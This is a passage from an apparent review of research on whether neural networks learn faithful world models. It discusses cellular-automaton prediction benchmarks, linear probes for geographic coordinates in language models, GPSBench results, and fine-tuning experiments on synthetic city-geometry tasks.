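*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) sets a much stricter target. Its worlds are 8 × 8 grids of black and white cells, and the grid's edges wrap around. A cell's next value depends on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. This gives 18 situations and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, including Conway's Game of Life. In Life, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three survives. All other cells are dead at the next step.

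The model sees eight frames and has to generate the next eight. The result counts as correct only if all 8 × 64 = 512 cells are right. There are four levels:

- Level 1 always uses the Game of Life, so the model can learn the rule in training.
- Level 2 uses new grids with any of the 131,072 training rules, and the model has to work out from the frames which rule applies.
- Level 3 uses the other 131,072 rules, which the model has never seen.
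- Level 4 also uses unseen rules, but the frames leave out a situation that the model needs. The model can infer the missing output from a regularity that all the rules at this level share: with three or four black neighbours, black and white cells have opposite outcomes.

At levels 2 and 3, Guo and Liu kept only sequences whose first eight frames showed every situation needed later. Without this filter, a third of the sequences would have lacked at least one, like the missing 101 above. The table gives the percentage of completely correct continuations, averaged over three training runs.

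| Standard model | Parameters | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 116,000 | 100 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 166,000 | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 2.9 million | 100 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 43.1 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6.6 million | 100 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
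| Diffusion model | 86,000 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The transformers process the grid as a sequence of cells and learn by next-token training. The convolutional network applies the same small filters across the grid and predicts one frame at a time. The diffusion model starts from noise and refines all eight future frames together.

Per-cell accuracy can be high even when most continuations fail. The convolutional network predicted about 96% of cells correctly one step ahead on unseen rules but completed only 19% of continuations. Those were probably easy worlds, such as ones that soon stop changing, because independent errors at this rate would almost never leave all 512 cells correct. Guo and Liu also retrained LifeGPT, an earlier transformer for the Game of Life, on their data. LifeGPT predicted at least 99.8% of cells correctly but completed 64% of continuations on average, with individual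 runs ranging from 47% to 95%.

One of the three six-layer runs and one of the three eight-layer runs never learned to use the evidence in the frames and scored 4%. These runs lower the averages, so the drop beyond four layers doesn't mean that larger transformers are worse at inferring rules. The other two eight-layer runs scored 85% and 69%. Longer training raised one six-layer run from 49% to 88%, but it didn't fix the eight-layer runs that got stuck. Larger models evidently trained less reliably, and no standard transformer was exact on unseen rules.

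Scores on seen and unseen rules are almost the same, so the successful transformers must be inferring rules from the frames instead of recalling them. The number of training rules may explain this. In *Generalization over different cellular automata rules*, Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev (2021) trained a convolutional network on only 300 rules with neighbourhoods of several sizes. It predicted 92% of cells correctly on those rules, 78% on new rules, and 70% when the new rules also had a larger neighbourhood than any in training. A network can learn to recognise 300 rules individually, which is much harder with 131,072. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

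### What the architectural changes supply

Guo and Liu attribute the failures to the models not reliably learning to combine information they had access to. Their changes combine that information in advance.

| Modified model | Parameters | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers, with last-frame neighbourhood | 167,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.2 |
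| Transformer, 4 layers, with last-frame neighbourhood | 926,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Single-frame convolution and attention | 142,000 | 100 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| Shifted keys and values, one lookup | 2,600 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 42.2 |
| Shifted keys and values, four lookups | 9,800 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Two-frame convolution and attention, one lookup | 3,800 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.5 |
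| Two-frame convolution and attention, four lookups | 11,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Two-frame convolutional network | 18,000 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Diffusion, trained frame by frame | 30,000 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 93.1 |

One set of changes concerns how the model identifies neighbouring cells. In a flattened grid, a cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 tokens back, but for a cell in the first column it is at the other end of the row, 57 tokens back. Many language models use rotary positions, which encode the distance between tokens. A two-layer transformer with this encoding completed only 39% of Game of Life continuations correctly, and 95% of its errors were at the edges of the grid. Encoding row and column separately raised the score to 100% with no extra parameters. The standard transformers in the first table had a separate learned vector for each position,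 and they learned the layout of Life without separate row and column encoding.

To handle an unseen rule, the model has to know each cell's neighbours and also connect that neighbourhood with its outcome in the next frame. The "last-frame neighbourhood" gives every token the 3 × 3 block around its cell in the previous frame, so each token contains both a neighbourhood and its outcome. This adds about 700 parameters to the two-layer transformer and raises its score on unseen rules from 25.8% to 99.9%.

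The smallest model makes the same connection inside the attention module. Attention compares the current position with a "key" stored at each earlier position and retrieves the "value" stored alongside it. Here the key describes a cell's neighbourhood in one frame, and the value comes from the same cell in the next frame, so when the model finds a matching neighbourhood, it retrieves the outcome directly. This model has 2,600 parameters and got every continuation right at the first three levels in all three runs.

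The last-frame neighbourhood supplies spatial and temporal information together, so Guo and Liu separated the two in another experiment. They gave one 144,000-parameter attention model different views of the past. When the model saw single frames, it reached 88% on unseen rules with learned positions and 16% without them. When its view covered both a situation and its outcome, it reached at least 99.8% with or without learned positions.

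A model that has to find the pairs itself can learn a shortcut. The single-frame model in the table spread its attention over many similar situations instead of picking out exact matches. That works when exact matches are plentiful. The model made no errors on situations that appeared at least 17 times in the frames, but on situations that appeared only once, it was wrong 7% to 23% of the time, depending on the run.

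Level 4 also requires the model to find the outcome for a cell of the opposite colour and reverse it. Four lookups were usually enough for this, but one often was not. The model with shifted keys and values also needed a loss that gave extra weight to these cases. Because these cases arise in only about two of every 10,000 sequences, Guo and Liu included them in 10% of the training data.

For diffusion models, the main problem was the order of generation. Later frames depend on earlier ones, but the standard model revises all frames together. Without retraining, an eight-layer diffusion model's score on Life rose from 42% to 99.9% when it finished each frame before starting the next. The order barely mattered on simulated billiard balls, because a ball's later position follows directly from its current position and velocity.

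The smallest network's design already contains much of the world model: only nearby cells matter, the rule is the same everywhere, and each outcome comes one frame after the situation that produces it. Training only has to learn the rest, much as a short attention window pushed the orbit models towards a force law. The network's perfect score shows that this structure is sufficient, but is little evidence of whether ordinary next-token training would discover it.

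Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging answer to that question in *Spatial Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer transformers with learned positions on rows and two-dimensional grids, using a new rule for each sequence. The models predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly on unseen deterministic rules, even when continuing from their own predictions.

These models appear to use a method that Kazemian and colleagues had worked out theoretically. In this method, the first layer gathers the cells that determine the next value, and the second finds earlier places with the same pattern and copies what followed. Blocking attention to the relevant cells in either layer lowered accuracy, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. Linear probes also detected the gathered pattern and the prediction at the expected stages.

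The same method works for rules that involve chance. If pattern c has occurred n times and value y followed it n(y) times, the best prediction is

P(y | c) = (n(y) + α) / (n + Vα)

where V is the number of possible values and α describes how the random rules were chosen. With two values and α = 1, a pattern that was followed by 1 on three of four occasions gives 1 a probability of 4/6. The trained models' predictions were extremely close to this formula.

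Kazemian and colleagues and Guo and Liu agree that a small transformer can represent the solution, but they differ on how readily training finds it. Kazemian and colleagues' two-dimensional task was easier, with neighbourhoods of five cells instead of nine, and they scored single cells rather than whole continuations. If errors were independent, 99.99% accuracy per cell would still leave a mistake in about 5% of 512-cell continuations. Guo and Liu's two-layer transformer had a far higher failure rate of 74%, so the stricter scoring can't account for the whole gap.

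### Does a complex rule teach something general?

Other researchers train models on cellular automata, hoping to improve their performance on unrelated tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate GPT-2 models on individual elementary rules. They then froze each model, attached new input and output layers, and trained only those layers on puzzles with coloured shapes and on predicting chess moves.

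Models trained on rules with more complex patterns generally did better. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for easy puzzles, 0.39 for hard ones and 0.44 for chess. Models trained on uniform or repeating patterns transferred poorly, while those trained on structured but irregular patterns did best on chess. Putting the rows in random order made the easy puzzles much slower to learn, so how the patterns change over time matters too.

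Some chaotic rules also transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to predict, although every elementary rule is perfectly predictable one step ahead. Of the three they name, Rule 150 computes the parity of three cells and Rule 105 computes its opposite. Parity is often hard for neural networks to learn because changing any one input reverses the answer, so the models trained on these two rules may have learned them less well.

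Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on complex rules paid more attention to earlier rows, although the current row alone determines the next one. They take this as a sign of a more sophisticated solution, which may be why the models transfer well. It could also mean that the models aren't faithful world models, which should make the same prediction for any two histories that end in the same row. But attention to a row doesn't show that the row affects the output, so the extra attention might be harmless. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether changing the earlier rows changed the prediction.

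Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network supplies the update rule. Lee and colleagues generated each sequence with a new random network, using a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible values per cell. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data before training them on text, code or mathematics.

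For models with 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 4% to 6%. It even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Automata that were hard to compress helped most with web text, while simpler ones helped most with computer code. Gains on reasoning tests were small. The share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

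Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network before the language training, and resetting the attention layers removed most of the benefit. Training on automata had also produced many attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. This process resembles the second stage of the method Kazemian and colleagues describe, and is useful in any sequence with repeated patterns. However, Lee and colleagues compared the automata-trained networks with untrained ones, and training on text also produces such heads.

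Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cast doubt on the gain itself. They reproduced one of the experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then changed only the scale of the token vectors' random starting values. This improved the model trained on text alone by 9.0%, and the automata no longer made any difference. Lee and colleagues had not tested this change, though they had tried other ways of setting the starting weights and found that none reproduced their gain.

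In further experiments, Stern and colleagues found that adding automata did help when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when there were a billion. With a fixed amount of computing, using part of it for automata never beat using all of it for text. The models began to lose their ability to predict automata as soon as language training started. Mixing in automata throughout training preserved that ability but did not significantly improve the models' language performance.

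Even where transfer occurs, it is poor evidence of a faithful world model. Each sequence in Lee and colleagues' data had a different rule, so the weights could not have stored the rule of any particular world. At most they held a general method for inferring rules from examples, and a model can use such a method without applying it reliably enough to get 512 cells right. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee transfer either. Uniform rules are easy to learn exactly, but models trained on them gained little on other tasks. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because its new tasks depend on the state of the world the model was trained on, whereas chess moves and web text don't depend on the state of a cellular automaton.

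## Maps of the Earth in language models trained on text

A lot of text is about the Earth, so researchers can compare what a language model has learned about places with a real map, even though ordinary text has no exact state to check the model against, as a game record or a row of cells does. They want to know whether the model has one consistent map or many separate facts, such as that Lyon is in France and that France borders Spain. A model with one map should give consistent answers however someone describes a place, much as a model with a faithful street map should treat two routes to the same corner alike.

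### Reading coordinates from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2 language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) encode locations and dates internally. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates, fed each name to a model, and saved the activations at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict either latitude and longitude or the date. The table gives R² for names the probes had not seen, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

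| Names | Number | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

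Probe accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made almost no difference to accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced it.

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B and trained probes to predict positions on a three-dimensional globe. The average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. That figure leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model couldn't say which country they were in, so it probably flatters the model.

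### Countries or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could succeed even if the model had no map, because the probe could learn one from its own training data. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, the probe could learn France's latitude from the French places in that data, do the same for every other country, and place each new landmark at the centre of its country.

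To test whether the model itself represents location, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average was 0.07 when the training data for the probe included other places in the same country and 0.16 when it didn't. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, since it could also have features for larger regions that cross national borders.

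They also found individual neurons whose activity follows location or date. Holding one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They switched off two "space neurons", one at a time, and each time listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's next-token prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten passages described climates, many of them tropical. For the other, the word to be predicted was often "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the continent's oldest cities.

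Gurnee and Tegmark consider the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses location and time. The experiments show that the neurons affect the model's output, but they don't show that the model uses coordinates, because a neuron that responded to tropical places, or to European ones, could produce the same lists.

Overall, they claim only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and they say that a representation of places and dates isn't a causal world model by itself. They suspect that the models use these ingredients in a fuller world model, but say they haven't shown it.

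### The same probes on fixed word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this result needs a language model. A fixed word vector is a list of numbers, the same in every sentence, that summarises which words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the vectors for the words in its name and trained the same kind of probe on the same data. Three standard sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models.

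The vectors contain clues to location that are unrelated to coordinates. Names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west tend to have vectors closer to those of American university names.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also tried "entity vectors" from Wikipedia, which give each article its own vector. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for latitude and longitude.

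| Representation | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on R². But their median error is twice as large, a real difference in precision that R² alone does not show. The entity vectors also have an advantage because each one is already tied to a specific place, while a language model has to infer which place a name refers to.

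Barenholtz says that language models keep clear advantages over fixed vectors, some of them substantial, and doesn't conclude that they lack world models. The comparison covers only what a probe can read, not causal or behavioural evidence, and includes no language model larger than Llama-2-7B. The results give good support to the narrower conclusion that accurate probes alone can't distinguish a model of the world from associations between words.

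### Why word statistics contain a rough map

A theoretical study explains why coordinates are so easy to read from word vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the idea that texts mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, and nearby dates likewise. If Pᵢ is how often word i appears and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear close together, they assume

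Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

where the function C depends only on distance. They prove that word vectors trained on such text arrange themselves in waves. For months, which form a loop, the position x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, and the main components of each vector are proportional to

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

The first pair puts the months in a circle, and later pairs add finer detail. If C falls off exponentially with distance at a rate set by σ, then for a large number of evenly spaced words

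aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

With σ = 1, the fifth wave is about a fifth as strong as the first, so the vectors encode the broad layout much more strongly than the fine detail. Similar waves appear for years and places, even though these don't form a loop, and a linear probe can add the waves up to approximate a coordinate. This may partly explain why probes on word vectors find the right region much more easily than the right spot within it.

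The layout doesn't depend on any particular sentence. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months still formed a circle in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

This makes the contrast between word associations and a map less sharp than Barenholtz's title suggests. If the associations depend on distance, they contain geographical information, and vectors that summarise them contain a blurred map. But such a map is only a layout, and its presence doesn't show that a model can use it to work out which of two cities is further north.

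### Positions within countries and missing continents

Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage comes mostly from identifying the right country. About 96% of the variation in latitude and longitude in this dataset is between countries. Predicting the average position of the places in the correct country therefore gives an R² of 0.96, which is higher than the Llama-2-7B probe's score. When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

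To measure how well each representation predicts position within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated the remainders. A predictor based only on the country scores 0. Every representation did poorly, though Llama-2-7B did best (third column of the table above).

A further experiment is more favourable to the language models. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall R² was practically zero, as expected, but its correlation within countries was higher than before:

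| Llama-2-7B activations | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Without country information | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Also without what word vectors share | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The standard probe probably gives little weight to local position because getting the country right reduces its error much more. The new probe can improve only by using local information, and it recovers a fair amount. Llama-2-7B therefore encodes more local geography than the standard probe shows. Most of the extra information remains after Barenholtz removes the part that averaged word vectors could predict linearly.

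Gurnee and Tegmark's data on American places, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, support the same conclusion. Probes trained only on these places, all within one country, reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86. The same objection may apply to states, though, since a probe could score well if the model encoded only which state each place is in.

Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Every representation did worse than always guessing the average position of all the test places. Across the five continents, Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the test places were a random sample. GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89. When the Americas were left out of training, the Llama-2-7B probe's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, about the difference in longitude between New York and Delhi.

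This seems to conflict with the country test, where the probes did much better than chance. But when a country is left out of the probe's training data, its neighbours are usually still there, and shared vocabulary may be enough to place it near them. Leaving out a continent usually removes the neighbours too. The continent test is also so hard that even a model with a good map could fail it. Without the Americas, the training data contains hardly any places far west of Greenwich, so the probe has to predict longitudes well outside its training range. If the model stores position as waves, as Karkada and colleagues' theory implies, a straight line fitted to one part of a wave will be very inaccurate further along.

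### Editing a city's location

Even an accurate map inside a model may not affect what the model writes, as the doubtful role of last-layer boards in chess models shows. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested for such an effect in two older language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's coordinates from the models' activations, then adjusted the activations to move the probe's reading towards the city's true location or away from it. The models got better at naming the city's country when the reading moved closer and worse when it moved away.

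This shows that the edited directions matter for questions about geography. But a city's coordinates and its country are closely linked, so an edit towards the right coordinates may also strengthen the model's information about the right country. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that researchers shouldn't score such edits against the true answers. A better test would follow the Othello interventions. Researchers could change the model's coordinates for Tokyo to a point on the coast of Peru and see whether its answers about Tokyo's country, neighbours and distance from Lima change to match.

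### Drawing the map from a model's answers

Another approach is to ask the model about points on the globe instead of examining its activations. In August 2025, an experimenter who writes as henry ran such a test, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) described soon afterwards. The test gives a model one pair of coordinates at a time and asks whether the location is over land or water. If the model's probabilities are available, the relative probability of "Land" and "Water" sets the shade of that point on a map. Otherwise, the experimenter asks four times and counts the answers. Most of the maps have one point for every two degrees of latitude and longitude, or about 16,000 points.

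The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which has half a billion parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. The 7-billion-parameter model's map had smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and larger models added recognisable versions of Africa and South America. Size wasn't the only factor. A version of one Qwen model trained for programming produced a much worse map than the general version, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than the older Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

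The smooth shapes are evidence that the model hasn't just memorised the coordinates of particular cities, since it would then probably draw spots of land around them. But even a crude rule about the numbers would produce smooth shapes, because neighbouring points have almost the same coordinates. The experiment tests whether a model has a consistent rule for turning coordinates into land or water, not whether it uses the same map to answer questions about Paris or the Nile. To test that, an experimenter could describe each point in two ways, such as by its coordinates and by its distance and direction from Paris, and compare the answers. A model may also draw a poor map only because it handles coordinates badly, just as a person who can find Madagascar on a globe may not know its latitude.

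### GPSBench and the latitude of Toronto

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on 17 kinds of question about coordinates and places, without letting them use tools or write out their reasoning. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4.5-Haiku, all since superseded. GPT-5.1 calculated distances between coordinates with 99.9% accuracy, but this takes only a formula, so it is little evidence of whether the model has a map.

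Naming the place at given coordinates requires geographical knowledge. Depending on the model, 59% to 97% of answers had the right country, 26% to 73% the right province or state, and only 1% to 23% the right city. The scoring is strict because the database gives each city a single point, so naming a neighboring suburb counts as wrong. On average, models correctly identified 14.7% of cities in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. *Coordinates from Context*, a 2025 study of location descriptions, also found that models were better at reasoning about locations than at recalling them. Recall errors averaged over 300 km for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

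Truong and colleagues conclude that the models have a general understanding of coordinates rather than having memorised pairs of coordinates and names. Part of their evidence is that shifting the coordinates randomly by around a kilometre hardly changed the answers. Also, when given a place name and its latitude, the models came within a tenth of a degree of the longitude only 8.3% of the time on average.

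Both results suggest that the models haven't memorised a database of exact coordinates. But a model could pass the first test by using only the first digits and looking up a fact about that part of the world. Either a blurred but consistent map or a collection of rough facts about regions would produce these results.

A smaller experiment with 22 questions about directions between cities gives a better idea of whether the facts fit together. Portland, Oregon, is almost two degrees further north than Toronto, but models tended to say that Toronto is further north, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Accuracy on questions that invite this mistake was 70%, and it rose to 100% when the question included the coordinates.

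The mistake suggests that the models relied on a fact about countries when they needed the positions of cities. Truong and colleagues didn't ask for the two latitudes separately, so it isn't clear whether the models had the right positions and failed to use them. Even people who have seen many maps make this kind of mistake, so the result is better evidence about how the models answer than about what they have stored.

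### Spatial problems without the Earth

Real places make it hard to separate reasoning from remembered facts, so other researchers train new models on artificial geography or give existing models invented spatial puzzles. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) uses three kinds of puzzle, written in English, Chinese and Arabic. In the first, the model is given the relative positions of some pairs of objects and has to infer those of another pair. In the second, it has to work out which way someone is facing after several turns, and in the third, it has to find a position after a series of moves, rotations and other changes.

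The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 49%, 28% and 62% of the English puzzles correctly. Linear probes for relative and final positions did best in the middle and later layers, with R² values of about 0.4, and did much worse near the output. The probes found no trace of the direction someone was facing. When An and colleagues replaced middle-layer activations with those for a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position, so the model used the representation even though it was weak.

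They also describe the representations as fragmented, because the features that mattered for different kinds of puzzle overlapped by only 12% to 18%. Some of this fragmentation may come from the method, since they extracted features from whichever layer worked best for each kind of puzzle. In their other causal result, they report that removing spatial features lowered accuracy on the facing-direction puzzles by 29%, but this is hard to interpret because the model was barely above chance on those puzzles before the removal.

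*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more positive results for simple scenes. Researchers changed the model's internal representation of an object's position, then asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the new position 74% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can use a representation of a single spatial relation, but it doesn't show that many relations fit together in one map.

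In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested most directly whether models form one map or store separate facts. They gave 11 open models, of up to about 70 billion parameters, short prompts about family trees, orderings and other relations. For example, they might tell a model that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. Larger models could infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

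A model could do this by giving each person a position in an overall scheme as it reads, so that Carol's activations already place her two generations below Alice. Or it could store the two links separately and combine them when asked. To find out which, Qin and colleagues took the activations for "Beth has a daughter, Carol" from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, and put them into the original prompt. If those activations stored Carol's overall position, the model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister. In most cases it still treated her as Alice's granddaughter, so it was combining separate links. In some cases, especially in family trees, its answers moved towards those that fit the other prompt.

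Separate links can still form a faithful world model. A street network is a set of links, and a driver can find any route by following them. But the links in these models can be inconsistent. Qin and colleagues edited a small set of stored values so that a model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. No single family tree fits both answers. If the model had stored one overall position for each person, both answers would have had to change together.

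These experiments concern relations that a model has just read, but geographical knowledge from training may work differently. Researchers could run the same kind of test on real places by editing a model so that it puts Portland south of Toronto, then asking it whether Toronto is north of Portland.

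## Maps learned from synthetic data: city coordinates and memorised graphs

With synthetic data, researchers decide exactly what information a model gets about each place, so they can see which kinds of information lead it to learn a map. With ordinary text, nobody can list everything a model has read about a city like Toronto. In one synthetic-data study, models answered geometry questions about cities. In another, they learned only which points of a network are neighbours.

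### Geometry questions about 5,075 cities

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses the positions of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people. Each city has a random identifier between 0 and 9999 that is unrelated to its location. The paper treats the world as flat, with ten units per degree of latitude or longitude. The training data consist of questions and answers, such as "dist(c_865,c_4879)=769", and never include a city's coordinates.

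| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | number |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | number |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Compass | In which direction is one city from another? | one of eight directions |
| Inside | Is a city inside the outline around several others? | true or false |
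| Perimeter | How long is the outline formed by several cities? | number |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | true or false |

The researchers trained small six-layer transformers on these sequences, one character at a time, with some models trained on a single task and others on several. In all but one of the single-task models, a linear probe could eventually read the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. The exception was the model trained only on crossing, which never did much better than chance. Adding any other task to the training made crossing learnable.

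The models differ greatly in ways the probe scores don't show. The researchers plotted each model's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The cities formed threads in the distance model, separate clusters in the compass model, and something like a sheet in the angle model. In the model trained on all seven tasks, the plot looked like a world map even without a probe. According to the companion paper *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, the single-task models also contain linear maps, but training on several tasks strengthens the map until it dominates the principal components.

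To compare two models, the researchers made a table for each one of how similar its vectors are for every pair of cities. They then measured how well the tables agree,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where K and L are the two tables after centring, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A score of 1 means that the two models arrange the cities identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. Leaving out the failed crossing model, scores between single-task models were as low as 0.48. Between models trained on two tasks each, they were all above 0.84. Models with no task in common also became more alike, and the effect levelled off at two or three tasks.

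This fits *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that models trained on more tasks have to capture more of the reality behind their data and therefore come to represent it in similar ways. *When do neural networks learn world models?* adds theoretical support by proving that models with a bias towards simple functions can recover the hidden variables behind a set of tasks, though the result is sensitive to the architecture. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, give a similar guarantee for systems that solve many classification tasks optimally.

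The number of tasks may not be the only cause of the convergence in the city models. Every model trained on 42 million rows, but each task had only a million different questions. A model trained on two tasks therefore saw twice as many different questions, each half as often.

### Adding Atlantis

A model with one shared map should learn a new city's position from one kind of question and use it to answer the others. To test this, the researchers invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called the region Atlantis. They fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one new city. They also mixed in some of the original data so that the model wouldn't forget the old cities. Then they asked it questions about Atlantis from all seven tasks.

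For tasks with numerical answers, they scored the improvement as

improvement = log(E_before / E_after) / log(E_before / E_old)

where E_before and E_after are the average errors on Atlantis before and after fine-tuning, and E_old is the error on ordinary cities. If fine-tuning cuts the error from 1,000 to 100, and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the improvement is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the model handles the new cities as well as the old ones.

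Fine-tuning on angles improved the answers to all seven kinds of question, but fine-tuning on distances improved only the answers about distance. A lack of information can't explain the difference, because the distances from a new city to three known cities that aren't in a line determine its position exactly, and the fine-tuning data contained about a thousand distance questions for each new city.

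The researchers then fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks. They expected the model to do about as well on each kind of question as it had after training on the better of the two tasks alone. The pairs that fell well short of this all included distance, so adding distance questions to a useful task could make the results worse than training on that task alone.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the old cities only and then applied it to Atlantis. The probe placed the new cities roughly correctly when the model had been fine-tuned on angles and compass directions, but it failed completely when the model had been fine-tuned on distances and perimeters. Across all the task pairs, errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was included. A model that had Atlantis in its original training data located it as well as anywhere else, so Atlantis isn't inherently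 difficult to represent. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same trouble with distance.

The plain-language summary of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes the new cities as ending up in a "disconnected corner". The model must have some information about their locations, since it can answer distance questions about them. But the computations for the other tasks apparently depend on the directions that encode the old cities' positions. The original training made all seven tasks work with the same vectors, while fine-tuning on distances rewards any change that gives the right distances. As with the orbit models, fine-tuning may not build on a representation even when a probe can read it.

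It is less clear why distance is the task that causes this. When the researchers trained a separate model on each task, the distance model's arrangement of the cities was the least like the others. More generally, fine-tuning on one task tended to help another more if the two single-task models were similar. The researchers say this correlation may help identify harmful tasks in advance. Only one of the seven tasks was clearly harmful, which is too few to determine which property of distance questions is responsible.

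### Two ways to store a ring of stations

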